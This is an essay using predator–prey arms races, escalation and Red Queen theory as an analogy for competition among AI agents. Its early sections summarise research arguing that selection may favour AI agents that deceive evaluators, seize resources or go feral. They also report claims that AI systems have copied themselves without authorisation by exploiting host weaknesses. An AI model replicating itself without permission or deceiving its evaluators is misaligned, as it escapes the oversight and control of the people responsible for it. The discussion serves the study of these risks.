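# Predator–prey arms races in evolution as an analogy for competition among AI agents

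## The question: does good defence make predation fail?

Predation is when one organism kills and eats another. Animals have hunted other animals for more than 500 million years, and predators still exist even though prey have evolved shells, spines, poisons, speed, large bodies and many ways of hiding. Biologists disagree about whether these defences have made hunting a less successful way to live or have mostly made both predators and prey use more resources to survive.

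People have lately begun to ask the same question about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. These agents compete for users, money and computing power, and some could come to rely on taking these things from others. People can cite nature to support either the view that good defences requiring few resources would make such behaviour die out, or the view that the contest would be long and use many resources.

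### Selection, fitness and lineages

Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace proposed natural selection in 1858. Any population, even of animals that breed as slowly as elephants, would grow without limit if nothing checked it. But food runs short, and winters, diseases and enemies kill, so only some of the young breed. If the young differ in ways that affect their chances of breeding, and their offspring inherit those differences, the helpful variants become more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells one of Darwin's examples, in which wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and leave more pups, which inherit their long legs.

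In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced evolution by natural selection to three conditions: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents pass on to their offspring whatever caused the difference. He was writing about organisms, but the conditions do not depend on DNA or on what the individuals are made of, so people can ask whether ideas, firms or software evolve in the same way. The conditions do not determine where a population ends up. If a type does better the rarer it is, selection reduces it when it is common and increases it when it is scarce, and the population settles at a mixture. A way of life can therefore decline under selection for a while and never disappear.

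Fitness is a type's expected success in leaving copies or descendants, compared with the other types present. The definition uses expected success because bad luck, such as a falling tree, can kill the fastest wolf in a pack even when speed is a good trait. Fitness is comparative because a type can grow in number and still become a smaller share of the population if another type grows faster. A lineage is a line of descent whose traits can change from one generation to the next, such as wolves or a series of AI models in which each version is derived from the last.

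### Predation and competition

A predatory strategy is a way of living by taking what another party holds, against that party's interest. In biology, the predator eats its prey. An AI agent might instead drain another agent's account, or run copies of itself on computers without the owner's consent. A strategy in this sense doesn't require a plan, so a starfish that pulls mussels open has a predatory strategy too.

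Competition for a scarce resource differs from predation. A lion and a leopard that hunt the same antelope each leave less food for the other, but neither takes anything the other already has, whereas the lion needs the antelope's own body. Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species*, argue that competing species usually diverge instead of evolving ever stronger adaptations against each other. For example, two bird species that share a supply of seeds can both benefit if one comes to specialise in large seeds and the other in small ones. A predator and the prey it depends on cannot divide a resource in this way.

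The distinction limits how far lessons from prey defences apply to AI agents. Armour doesn't protect an animal from a rival that eats the same food faster. Similarly, a well-guarded account doesn't stop an AI agent's customers from leaving for a cheaper one. Much of what people call ruthless competition among AI agents is of this sort, and we can learn little about it from the evolution of shells and poisons.

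### The hope and its four premises

This section tests the hope that if defence takes few resources, aggression will stop benefiting the aggressor and selection will remove it. Carlsmith discusses a version of this hope in *Can goodness compete?* (2025), a talk on whether good values can remain competitive in the very long run. He worries about "locust-like" value systems, whose only aim is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. He says people often tell him they are confident that war in space would favour the defender. If they are right, peaceful parties could keep what they have with a modest use of resources. Carlsmith does not share their confidence. He points out that without such an advantage, the peaceful side has to build up an arsenal against an opponent that has no wish to stop.

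A little arithmetic shows why the hope is reasonable. Let *p* be the chance that an attack succeeds, *V* what the attacker gains if it does, and *c* the cost of trying. The average return on an attack is then *pV* − *c*. Let *w* be what the same time and effort would bring in by some other way of living. Attack is the better living only when

*pV* − *c* > *w*.

Take *V* = 10, *c* = 2 and *w* = 2. If half of all attacks succeed, the return is 3 and attacking is worthwhile. If a defence cuts the success rate to 30 per cent, the return is 1 and the attacker would do better at something else. The break-even point is 40 per cent, so a defence that still lets three attacks in ten through is good enough, provided nothing else changes.

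To get from there to the disappearance of predators, the hope needs four premises:

1. Defence can be cheap: it can cost its owner little compared with the loss it prevents.
2. Defence lowers the return on attack.
3. A lower return makes predatory strategies rarer, instead of making predators stronger or sending them to other victims.
4. AI agents under selection would behave in the same way.

A defence that is easy to set up can fail to reduce the attacker's return, because it may also be easy to break. For example, a four-digit code takes almost no effort to set, but a program with unlimited guesses will find it almost at once.

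It is harder to show that a lower return makes predators rarer, and most of the biology bears on this step. The arithmetic above changed only *p*, but in a living population the other quantities change too. Thicker shells increase the advantage of a crab with a slightly stronger claw over other crabs, so the defence selects for better attackers and *p* rises again. Or the crabs switch to prey with thinner shells, in which case the defence protects its owner but doesn't make predation less worthwhile for crabs. And *w* may be close to zero. A tiger cannot take up grazing when deer become hard to catch, so poor hunting will reduce the number of tigers without changing how they live.

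*Evolution in the Consumer Age* (Vermeij, 2002), a review of predation in the fossil record, concludes that predators have had the evolutionary advantage over long stretches of time in senses, movement and force. The exception is passive defence, where escalation favours the prey. Passive defences, such as armour, toxicity and large size, work without any action at the time of attack. They offer the best support for the hope that good defence makes predation fail. But the review also finds that predators' power and prey's defences have both increased through time, which would be surprising if defence had been causing predators to fail.

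That joint increase is central to the rival reading, in which defences mainly commit both sides to devoting more and more resources to the contest. Thicker shells select for stronger claws, which select for still thicker shells, and each side ends up better equipped than its ancestors but no better off against its present enemy. Dawkins and Krebs call such a series of adaptations and counter-adaptations an arms race, and in Vermeij's own escalation hypothesis, enemies are the main drivers of adaptation over geological time. Neither side can safely stop alone. A snail that put less energy into its shell would have more for eggs, but a crab would eat it before it laid many.

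Arms races can end, however, and Dawkins and Krebs describe several ways. One lineage may drive the other extinct. One may reach its best attainable state and so keep the other from reaching its own. Or both may settle where neither can improve by a small change. Some races never settle and instead cycle. The hope that good defence will make predation fail in effect depends on one of the first two outcomes, with the prey winning.

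### Four meanings of success

People who disagree about whether predators are failing may be measuring different things. "Success of predation" can mean the share of attacks that succeed, the number of predators, or their share of something larger, such as all the species in a region or all the energy that passes through its food web. It can also mean the fitness of predators compared with organisms that get their energy in other ways.

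An invented example shows how much these can differ. A bay holds 100 crabs that hunt live snails and 100 that scavenge. A crab that gets five meals a week leaves one surviving descendant, and the number of descendants is proportional to meals. At the start, each hunter attacks ten snails a week and opens five, each scavenger also finds five meals, and the bay produces 5,000 meals' worth of snails a week. Then the snails evolve thicker shells. In one version, the water also becomes richer, so the bay produces twice as many snails and more carrion, and hunters fail more often but meet far more prey. In the other, the water stays the same and the hunters learn to test a shell before committing to an attack.

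| | At the start | Thicker shells, richer water | Thicker shells, choosier hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per hunter per week | 10 | 24 | 5 |
| Snails opened per hunter per week | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Meals per scavenger per week | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| **Share of attacks that succeed** | 50% | 25% | 80% |
| **Hunters in the next generation** | 100 | 120 | 80 |
| **Hunters' share of snail production** | 10% | 6% | 8% |
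| **Hunters' fitness relative to scavengers** | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

In the richer water, the success rate halves and the number of hunters rises by a fifth. Together they eat 600 snails a week instead of 500, but their numbers fall relative to the scavengers, which multiply faster. With choosier hunters, the success rate rises to 80 per cent while hunting declines by every other measure. Someone who saw only the success rates would think hunting was thriving in the second case, and would not guess that the number of hunters had grown in the first. Counting species can also mislead. If the hunters split into two species, they make up a larger share of the bay's species, even though there are no more crabs than before and they eat no more.

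The hope is a claim about fitness, because fitness determines whether a way of life spreads or shrinks relative to others. Fitness is also the hardest of the four to observe, and evidence about predators usually concerns one of the other three. A low success rate proves little about fitness. Vermeij lists three properties that make predation a strong force in evolution: it is universal, encounters are frequent, and attacks often fail. Failed attacks matter because the surviving prey can breed and pass on whatever saved them, and no defence could evolve in response if every attack succeeded.

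### Why AI agents might come under selection

This matters for AI agents only if something like selection acts on them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, made an early and much-discussed case that it does, based on Lewontin's conditions. AI agents vary because different developers build them and different users adapt them. Developers retain what works by copying a successful system, modifying it, training a new one on its data or imitating its behaviour. Hendrycks counts any of these as retention, since selection needs only some resemblance between one version and the next. Some agents also spread further than others, and he defines an AI system's fitness as the degree to which it propagates. He then argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will favour agents that deceive, gather power and work under weak constraints, whether or not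 anyone wants such agents.

Later work mostly accepts that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions but disagrees about what follows. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, compare today's AI to dogs, many of which breeders have selected for meekness and obedience. Such breeding also meets the conditions. They argue that selection favours whatever people want as long as people decide which systems to copy, and that the danger comes if AI systems "go feral" and reproduce without supervision. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They write that selfish replication in such ecosystems reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is more reassuring,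 arguing that people select AI for usefulness and that this makes it submissive, the opposite of selfish or dominant.

That reassurance doesn't cover predatory strategies, because an agent can be useful to its owner and still harm everyone else. Boudry and Friederich make this point about fighting dogs and military AI, whose breeders want aggression, and they warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". An agent that faithfully serves its owner by taking from strangers is fully domesticated, but it is also a predator in the sense used here. Selection can therefore favour predatory strategies even while AI remains under human control, as long as owners profit from them.

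In two mathematical models from 2026, the outcome depends on how people allocate the resources AI systems need to reproduce. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while people allocate computing power among them. Without further assumptions, fitness need not rise over time. It converges on the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper bound and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of faithful copies of itself, which is a strong form of retaining what works. If deceiving human evaluators increases a system's share of computing power, selection favours deception along with ability. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) treats AI models as lineages that replicate when people deploy them or train new models on their outputs, and that compete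 for computing power, capital and attention. In this model, helping people slows a lineage's growth, but it can still be an advantage if a failure disables many copies at once and people choose to restore the helpful ones first. The advantage shrinks as AI systems learn to restore themselves.

In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry argues that AI is further from evolving outside human control than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answer that AI systems have already replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. They grant that evolution did not produce these abilities, but a system that can copy itself in this way no longer needs a breeder's permission to reproduce.

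## Escalation, coevolution and the Red Queen

Suppose the snails in a bay evolve thicker shells over a few million years, and the crabs that eat them evolve stronger claws. Biologists explain such patterns with three ideas that people often confuse: escalation, coevolution and the Red Queen.

In escalation, species evolve in response to their enemies. Snails evolve thicker shells because crabs eat them, but crabs evolve stronger claws mainly because of their own enemies, such as octopuses and rival crabs. In coevolution, snails and crabs change each other, so thicker shells are one reason claws get stronger. The Red Queen hypothesis adds that each species has to keep adapting just to do as well as before, because the species around it keep adapting too.

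These differences affect whether good defence is likely to make predation fail. Under coevolution, a better shell can lead crabs to evolve better attacks, which cancel part of the snails' gain. Under escalation, a better shell has little effect on how crabs evolve, so the snails keep their gain until the crabs improve for other reasons. Under the Red Queen hypothesis, neither side keeps a gain for long.

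### Escalation

Vermeij set out the escalation hypothesis at length in a 1987 book. In his account, some organisms become better at getting and keeping resources, and species that face them as enemies either adapt or live within the limits these enemies set. Enemies include competitors as well as predators. When a strong competitor takes over the best feeding grounds on a shore, a weaker species may improve, or it may survive somewhere colder or with less food, where the competitor doesn't thrive.

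Dietl and Kelley (2002), in *The Fossil Record of Predator-Prey Arms Races*, contrast this top-down view with coevolution, in which prey also drive the evolution of their predators. Under escalation, prey have little effect on how predators evolve because a predator usually loses only a meal when an attack fails, an asymmetry that biologists call the life–dinner principle. Dietl and Kelley make an exception for dangerous prey. A snake that swallows a poisonous newt may die, so the newt's poison can strongly affect how snakes evolve.

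Thick shells and strong claws in the same rocks fit both escalation and coevolution, so the fossils of one predator and one prey are rarely enough to tell which is right. Dietl and Kelley recommend looking at the other species that lived alongside them and ranking those species by how strongly they affected the pair. For example, if crabs' claws grew stronger when new predators of crabs arrived, that would favour escalation. They also suggest the answer may depend on the time scale. Prey probably exert some selection on their predators over short periods, but over evolutionary time powerful predators probably set the overall direction, because predators and prey have unequal control of resources.

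Escalation doesn't have to be steady. Shells, claws and fast muscles take energy and materials, and Vermeij expects most improvement when these are plentiful. Dietl (2007), in *On the Circumstances of Opportunity in Escalation*, reviewed tests of the hypothesis on single lineages and found that this pattern holds better for new devices than for improvements to old ones. Lineages did not always improve their existing defences and weapons in the periods that seemed to favour innovation. A snail lineage may therefore keep thickening its shell in ordinary times but evolve a new kind of defence only when resources are unusually plentiful.

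### Arms races and Abrams's objection

The arms race Dawkins and Krebs describe is one kind of coevolution. Flowers and bees also shape each other's evolution, but Dawkins and Krebs use them as an example of two sides that may both stop changing.

Dawkins and Krebs also apply the term "arms race" to contests that have nothing to do with predation. Males of one species may evolve ever larger bodies to fight each other, and ant queens and workers have conflicting interests in how the colony divides its investment in offspring. Crabs evolve attack and snails evolve defence, whereas the fighting males all evolve the same kind of trait. Dawkins and Krebs do not claim that arms races cause all evolutionary change, or even most of it.

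In 1986 the ecologist Peter Abrams argued that mathematical models do not support the arms race as a general description of how predators and prey evolve. In an arms race, better predators lead to better-defended prey, and better-defended prey lead to better predators. But selection depends on how much an animal benefits from slightly better attack or defence, and an improvement in its enemy can increase that benefit, reduce it or leave it unchanged.

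Suppose an extra millimetre of snail shell stops half the crabs in a bay. If the crabs attack more often, the extra millimetre saves more snails than before, and shells get thicker. But if the crabs become so strong that the extra millimetre stops none of them, it only wastes material. Selection may then favour snails with thinner shells that breed before a crab finds them.

The predator's side is less intuitive. Let a crab's weekly catch be

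*a* × *g* × *R*,

where *a* is the crab's strength, *g* is how easily the snails' shells give way, and *R* is how common the snails are. Start with *a* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and *R* = 10. The catch is five snails a week, and suppose that this is just enough to keep the number of crabs steady. A crab that is 10 per cent stronger catches 5.5, so its extra strength brings it half a snail.

Now the snails evolve thicker shells, and *g* falls to 0.25. The average catch drops to 2.5, and 10 per cent more strength adds only a quarter of a snail. The thicker shells have made strength less valuable, so they don't select for stronger crabs. With less food, the crabs decline in number, and the snails multiply until *R* reaches 20. The average catch is then five again, and 10 per cent more strength again adds half a snail. If the drawbacks of strength haven't changed, the best claw is the same as before.

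This happens for any value of *g*. The crab population is steady only when the average crab catches what it needs, so snail numbers rise until they make up for the thicker shells. In this model, better defence therefore lowers the return on attack only temporarily. It leads to more snails, but it doesn't improve the crabs or leave the average crab with less to eat in the long run.

The result assumes that claw strength and shell weakness multiply. If a crab can instead open only shells weaker than its claw, thicker shells may leave only the strongest crabs able to eat. This creates intense selection for stronger claws, and the arms race can begin.

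Later models support part of the arms-race idea. When attack and defence combine multiplicatively and populations are stable, prey always evolve better escape in response to better predators, but predators respond to better escape only for a while. When predator and prey numbers cycle, predators often do evolve a higher average capture rate in response to better escape. Traits can also cycle, which is more likely when a predator does best by matching its prey, say in size, than when it has to be stronger or faster.

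### Van Valen's law

The Red Queen hypothesis began as an explanation of a pattern in extinctions. Leigh Van Valen, a biologist at the University of Chicago, published it in 1973 in a journal he had founded, after several leading journals rejected the paper. According to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, he used the geological lifespans of 25,000 groups of organisms to argue that extinction rates had stayed constant over very long periods.

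His method was to plot survivorship curves, which show how many members of a group, such as the genera in an order, lasted at least a given time. Suppose a tenth of the genera die out every million years, whatever their age. Of 1,000 genera that arise together, 900 are left after one million years, 810 after two and 729 after three. In general, the number left after time *t* is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ *e*^(−*δt*),

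where *N*₀ is the number at the start and *δ* is the extinction rate. On a logarithmic scale this gives a straight line. If older genera were safer, the line would flatten with age, and if genera wore out, it would become steeper. With a loss of a tenth per million years, half the genera are gone after about 6.6 million years, and half of the rest after another 6.6 million.

Van Valen restated the finding a few years later in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*. He wrote that in all or almost all ecologically similar groups with data, the members' chance of extinction had stayed constant within the error of the observations. The chance differed from one group to another, so ammonites and mammals could both have straight survivorship lines with different slopes. Palaeontologists came to call this constancy Van Valen's law. In *Taxonomic survivorship curves and Van Valen's Law*, Raup accepted survivorship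 curves as a valuable tool but suggested several improvements, including a way to combine extinct and living groups in a single curve.

According to the law, a genus that has existed for 50 million years is no safer from extinction than one that has existed for five million. This is surprising if adaptation makes a lineage better at surviving, because the older genus has had ten times as long to adapt. Van Valen's explanation was that a species' environment consists largely of other species, which also adapt. He thought of evolution as approximately a zero-sum game, in which whatever one species gains, others lose. A species that gets better at capturing energy leaves less for its neighbours, which then adapt and take it back, leaving the species where it started. OxfordStrat's *Leigh Van Valen* quotes him as adding that a species' most important adversary may change from time to time.

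Van Valen named the Red Queen hypothesis after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that in her country it takes all the running you can do to keep in the same place. Coevolution needs no change in climate or geology to keep going. In *Running with the Red Queen*, Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014) quote Van Valen's description of it as a "perpetual motion" of the environment each species faces.

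A constant extinction rate doesn't prove that any of this happens. If species mostly died out because of volcanic eruptions or changes in sea level that struck old and young lineages alike, the survivorship curves would also be straight. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, argue that nobody has found a persuasive causal link between the law, which describes groups over millions of years, and the explanation, which concerns adaptation from one generation to the next.

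### Does the chase come to rest?

In 1984 Nils Stenseth and John Maynard Smith built a mathematical model of coevolution. In it, a species' lag load is its distance from the best state it could reach in its present environment. Biologists often picture that state as the peak of a hill the species is climbing. The larger the lag, the faster the species evolves, but other species keep moving the peak. As Vermeij and Roopnarine describe the model, species always approach their peaks without ever reaching them.

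In a simplified version with two species, each species starts with a lag of 10 and closes a tenth of its lag in every generation. Each unit of improvement in one species moves the other's peak away by *b* units. If *b* = 1, each species gains one unit per generation and loses one, so both lags stay at 10 for ever, as in the Red Queen's race. If *b* = 0.5, the lags fall to 9.5, then to about 9.0 and eventually almost to zero, and evolution stops. If *b* = 1.5, the lags grow to 10.5 and keep growing until at least one species is too poorly adapted to survive. In this version, evolution continues indefinitely only if *b* is exactly 1, which amounts to Van Valen's zero-sum assumption.

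Three years later Michael Rosenzweig, Joel Brown and Thomas Vincent modelled the traits themselves, letting two or three species evolve together with up to five traits changing at once. Traits kept evolving if they had no limit and were always better when more extreme. They stopped evolving if they had a limit, or if a species could improve them only at the expense of another trait. The same pattern held when a species had both kinds of trait.

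The resting point is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that no rare variant does better than the common type. Rosenzweig and his colleagues pointed out that unlimited traits may not exist, in which case the Red Queen's race would not happen. A snail has to build its shell and carry it around, so at some thickness another millimetre would reduce its egg production more than the extra protection would increase it. Evolution resumes only when something loosens such a trade-off, so the expected pattern is long pauses and short bursts.

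Predation continues when evolution pauses. At the resting point, the crabs still hunt snails and the snails still grow thick shells. If trade-offs stop most arms races, the resources needed for attack and defence will not grow without end, but both sides will keep using them, and predators will still catch enough prey to survive.

### Are the Red Queen's assumptions true?

Vermeij and Roopnarine agree with Rosenzweig and his colleagues about trade-offs, but also argue that the Red Queen hypothesis relies on false assumptions. One is that adaptation is continuous. Against this, they cite overwhelming fossil evidence of species that show no lasting adaptive change for tens of thousands to millions of years.

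They explain this by arguing that organisms usually only have to be good enough. Mussels grow faster and larger below the low-tide line, but they are rare there and form dense beds higher on the shore, where predators have less access to the adults. Hermit crabs usually live in shells that are too small for them to lay as many eggs as they could. Biologists often find wild lizards with empty stomachs. All these animals would do better with fewer enemies or more resources, but they persist without continuous adaptation. Many organisms can also respond to an enemy without genetic change, for example by learning or by growing a defence only when an enemy is near.

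The examples show that animals can survive for a long time in conditions that don't suit them best. Selection on the animals may be weak, or a trade-off may be holding a strongly selected trait in place. In either case, a new enemy doesn't necessarily lead to a new adaptation.

Another assumption is that organisms are important causes of extinction. Vermeij and Roopnarine find that most clear cases come from islands and island-like places such as lakes. Species that people introduce to continents or oceans rarely if ever wipe out the native ones. When a barrier between two regions disappears and their species mix, both regions usually end up with more species than before. Humans are a large exception, but Vermeij and Roopnarine attribute this to technology that no earlier species had.

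The main reason is that most victims have a refuge, a place or way of life where the enemy is absent or ineffective. New predators, competitors or diseases may drive a species out of the best parts of its habitat, but it survives in the deep sea or a mountain forest. Sea lilies and brachiopods (shelled animals that look a little like clams) were once more widespread in shallow water than their modern relatives are. A smaller range can make extinction more likely, but a refuge may be safer than the old habitat. Deep water is already less productive, so its inhabitants may suffer less when productivity collapses.

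If Vermeij and Roopnarine are right, enemies in arms races rarely drive their victims extinct, except on islands and in lakes. The predator may still keep the richer habitat, so the victim's survival isn't a defeat for the predator. But most of the evidence is about species attacked by new enemies, so it doesn't settle whether well-defended prey can starve a predator that has nothing else to eat.

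Vermeij and Roopnarine also dispute Van Valen's law itself. Their best evidence comes from foraminifera, single-celled plankton whose shells provide an excellent fossil record of the past 65 million years. Many genera were short-lived after large extinctions, which suggests that young genera were at higher risk. The risk rose again as genera grew old. Risk also varies with an animal's way of life. Among mammals, for example, large top predators have tended not to last as long as predators lower in the food chain. Vermeij and Roopnarine also reject the zero-sum assumption, arguing that the supply of resources has grown over time.

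### A game with three species

Most theory about arms races involves only two species. To see what happens with a third, Vermeij and Roopnarine built a simple game. Species A, B and C each have one trait that can rise or fall, such as shell thickness. Each species responds to each of the other two by changing its trait in either the same direction or the opposite one. There are six responses with two possibilities each, which gives 2⁶ = 64 different games.

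Every game starts when A's trait rises by one. In each later round, how a species' trait changes depends only on which of the others moved in the round before. The trait moves one unit for each of them, in the direction the rules give. If one response is up and the other is down, the trait stays where it is.

In game 13, A follows both B and C. B moves against both A and C. C follows A and moves against B.

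| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | −3 | 3 |

In round 1, only A moves. In round 2, B moves against A and falls to −1, while C follows A and rises to 1. A stays at 1 because B and C did not move in round 1. In round 3, A follows both B and C, whose opposite moves cancel, so it stays at 1 again. B moves against C's rise and falls further, while C moves against B's fall and rises further. Every later round repeats round 3, so A stays at 1 while B falls and C rises forever.

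Vermeij and Roopnarine publish this result, but their appendix describes the rules differently. There, each row of plus and minus signs lists the effects that a species has on the other two. Under that reading, B and C would only go up and down. The published result appears only if each row lists the effects that a species receives.

Vermeij and Roopnarine report that all three traits keep moving in one direction in 3 of the 64 games. In another 8, A stays constant while the other two keep moving, as in game 13. In the remaining 53, no trait has a lasting direction. They count only the 3 games as Red Queen dynamics and conclude that less than 5 per cent of three-species interactions should show continuous adaptation by all three species.

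The correct number under their rules is 4. Game 23 is game 45 with the names of B and C swapped, so the two games must have the same kind of outcome. But the published table lists game 45 as directional for all three species and game 23 as an oscillation. In game 23 the traits actually go from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, −1) and then (3, 2, −2), and they continue in the same directions. The totals should be 4, 8 and 52, which raises the share to about 6 per cent but leaves the argument largely unchanged.

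A bigger problem is that the percentage treats all 64 games as equally likely, which they aren't in nature. Suppose A is a predator whose trait is strength of attack, and B and C are prey species whose trait is defence. If both prey are in an arms race with the predator, four of the six responses are already fixed, because attack and defence push each other up. Only the two prey's responses to each other can vary, which leaves four games. If each prey improves when the other does, perhaps because the predator turns to whichever is easier to catch, all three traits rise for ever. If one prey improves but the other relaxes, all change soon stops. If both relax, the traits swing up and down. One of the four games is therefore a permanent arms race, a larger share than 6 per cent but still a minority.

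Abrams's objection applies to the responses this example assumes, since better-defended prey may not lead to better predators. The game also leaves out trade-offs, limits and changes in population size. It makes all effects equally strong, so opposite effects cancel exactly. A small difference in strength could turn a standstill into slow change. The game shows that a third species can easily stop an arms race that two species would have continued, but not how often this happens in nature.

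Vermeij and Roopnarine match two of the directional games to a real case. In experiments by Levi Morran and colleagues, nematode worms evolved alongside a bacterium that infects them. The worms came to reproduce sexually more often, and the bacterium became more infectious. Vermeij and Roopnarine treat male and female worms as two separate players. This choice affects the outcome, because two competing species with a shared disease would follow rules under which no trait has a lasting direction.

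### What defenders of the Red Queen reply

Brockhurst and colleagues think that biologists underestimate how much evolution Red Queen dynamics drive. They argue that conflict between organisms can keep evolution going without any change in the physical environment, and they point out that this does not require endless growth in weapons and defences. They do not base their case on Van Valen's law, which they call controversial.

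In the fluctuating Red Queen, a parasite adapts to the most common type of host, so rare types have an advantage. They spread until they are common, and the parasite then adapts to them. Freshwater snails and the parasitic worms that infect them are one example. In the chase Red Queen, the victim evolves away from its enemy in a new direction, and the enemy follows. For instance, lodgepole pines have changed the form of their cones, and the crossbills that eat their seeds have changed the form of their bills.

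Only the escalatory Red Queen resembles an arms race as people usually imagine it, with each side under selection to exceed the other. Brockhurst and colleagues accept that such a race may settle down or end in extinction, but it can also reverse. When a defence becomes too great a burden, selection may favour less of it, and once both sides have disarmed a little, a new race can begin. The burden of defence would then produce a cycle instead of the permanent rest that Rosenzweig and his colleagues expected. There is less evidence for the downward part of the cycle. It includes studies of chemical defences in wild parsnips and the webworms that eat them, and places where the poison of newts and the resistance of the snakes that eat them do not match.

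Laboratory experiments with a bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, and a virus that infects it show how the drawbacks of resistance can change the type of contest. In nutrient-rich broth, the bacteria at first became more resistant and the virus more infectious, as in an arms race. After a long period, general resistance and infectiousness stopped rising, and different types of bacteria and virus began to replace one another instead. The switch seems to have happened because resistance increasingly reduced the bacteria's fitness in other ways. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance reduces fitness more, both sides also kept evolving, but types replaced one another from the start.

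Brockhurst and colleagues agree with Vermeij and Roopnarine that two-species models are too simple, but they draw a different conclusion. Any pair of enemies probably meets for only a limited time, because one side dies out, escapes or moves on to another partner. New pairs keep forming, and both sides are likely to evolve quickly early in a new conflict. A community could therefore keep changing even though each arms race within it is short.

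The two sides agree more about predators than about evolution as a whole. Vermeij and Roopnarine accept that the Red Queen applies to short episodes of tight coevolution, such as those between a host and its parasite. Brockhurst and colleagues take much of their evidence from hosts and parasites, and they expect less Red Queen evolution in many predator–prey pairs because selection on predator and prey is so unequal. Like Dietl and Kelley, they make an exception for prey that can injure or poison their attackers.

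## Who gets ahead, predator or prey

The life–dinner principle holds that selection should act more strongly on prey than on predators, because a rabbit that loses a chase dies while a fox loses only a meal. Dawkins and Krebs concluded that prey should tend to be ahead in an arms race. Dawkins later proposed the rare-enemy principle, which holds that a species adapts weakly to an enemy it seldom meets. This principle often favors predators. Rabbits usually far outnumber foxes, so a rabbit may rarely meet a fox, whereas a fox has to hunt rabbits all the time.

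Queller and Strassmann (2018), in *Evolutionary Conflict*, suggest measuring who is ahead by comparing the actual outcome of a conflict with the outcome that would be best for each side. In a chase, the outcome is the chance that the fox catches the rabbit. The best value is 0 for the rabbit and 1 for the fox, so if the actual chance is 0.3, the rabbit has 70 per cent of the power and the fox 30 per cent. Queller and Strassmann warn that individual predators can win without any benefit to predators as a group, since foxes would go hungry if they caught rabbits so easily that the rabbits died out.

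### How much is at stake, and how often

The strength of selection on a trait depends on how often the trait matters and how much difference it makes each time. Suppose ten foxes live in a valley and each chases rabbits 50 times a year. A rabbit that is caught loses all its future offspring, while a fox that catches a rabbit gains 2 per cent more offspring. Suppose also that a faster rabbit is 10 percentage points less likely to be caught in a chase, and a faster fox is 10 points more likely to make a catch.

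The faster fox has 10 per cent more offspring (50 × 0.1 × 2 per cent). The faster rabbit's gain depends on how many other rabbits share the danger.

| Rabbits in the valley | Chases per rabbit per year | Gain to a faster rabbit | Gain to a faster fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 500 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 5% | 10% |

In every row, the rabbit has 50 times as much at stake in a chase as the fox. The life–dinner principle gives the right answer with 250 rabbits, and the rare-enemy principle does with 1,000. The two effects balance at 50 rabbits per fox, because each fox then takes part in 50 times as many chases as each rabbit. The sums are rough because a rabbit can die only once, so its risks from separate chases don't simply add up.

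The weak point of the example is the 2 per cent, because a single missed meal matters little to a fox but a long run of them can kill it. Queller and Strassmann consider the life–dinner principle incomplete for this reason, and they call the rare-enemy effect "probably sounder". Dawkins and Krebs had seen the problem and replied that a fox that often fails will eventually starve, but it may breed first. Which side gets ahead depends on how quickly hunger kills predators, and on what else kills them and their prey.

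### When each principle prevails

*Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* (McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, 2024) combines both principles in one mathematical model. In the model, predators attack prey at random, one at a time. Both populations stay the same size because the young of the survivors replace every animal that dies. An animal that lives longer has more chances to supply a replacement, so its fitness is proportional to its lifespan.

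Let *a* be the number of attacks each predator makes in a year, *p* the share of attacks that succeed, and *r* the number of prey per predator. Prey then die at the rate

*m* + *ap*/*r*,

where *m* covers every cause of death except this predator. It can include other predators, if they hunt in a way that calls for a different defence. The predators die at the rate

*M* + *b*/(*ap*),

where *M* covers the deaths that successful hunting cannot prevent, and *b* measures how easily a predator starves. Losing one kill a year matters little to a predator that makes fifty, but a lot to one that makes two. McLean and colleagues find that selection is stronger on the prey when

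*b* < (*ap*)² × *M*/(*rm*).

Rearranging this formula shows that selection is stronger on the prey if the share of prey deaths caused by predation is larger than the share of predator deaths caused by hunger.

For example, suppose each predator makes ten attacks a year, half of them succeed, and *m*, *M* and *b* are all 1. With 20 prey per predator, predation causes 20 per cent of prey deaths and hunger causes 17 per cent of predator deaths, so selection is slightly stronger on the prey. With 50 prey per predator, predation causes 9 per cent of prey deaths, and selection is stronger on the predators. If prey died only from predation and predators only from hunger, both shares would be 100 per cent and selection would be equally strong on both sides, however easily the predators starved.

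The rule also shows why it is hard for prey to build a large lead. Suppose the prey in the first case improve until only a fifth of attacks succeed. Predation now causes 9 per cent of prey deaths, while hunger causes a third of predator deaths. Selection for further improvement is therefore weaker in the prey and much stronger in the predators.

In a second model, McLean and colleagues let running speed evolve. Within each species, speed follows a bell curve, and the faster animal wins the chase. Selection on speed is strongest when the two species are equally fast on average, because a little extra speed then decides many chases. An improvement of a tenth of a standard deviation changes the chance of a kill by about 3 percentage points. If the predators are two standard deviations faster on average, they win 92 per cent of chases, and the same improvement changes the chance of a kill by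 about 1 point. If they are four standard deviations faster, it changes the chance by a twentieth of a point.

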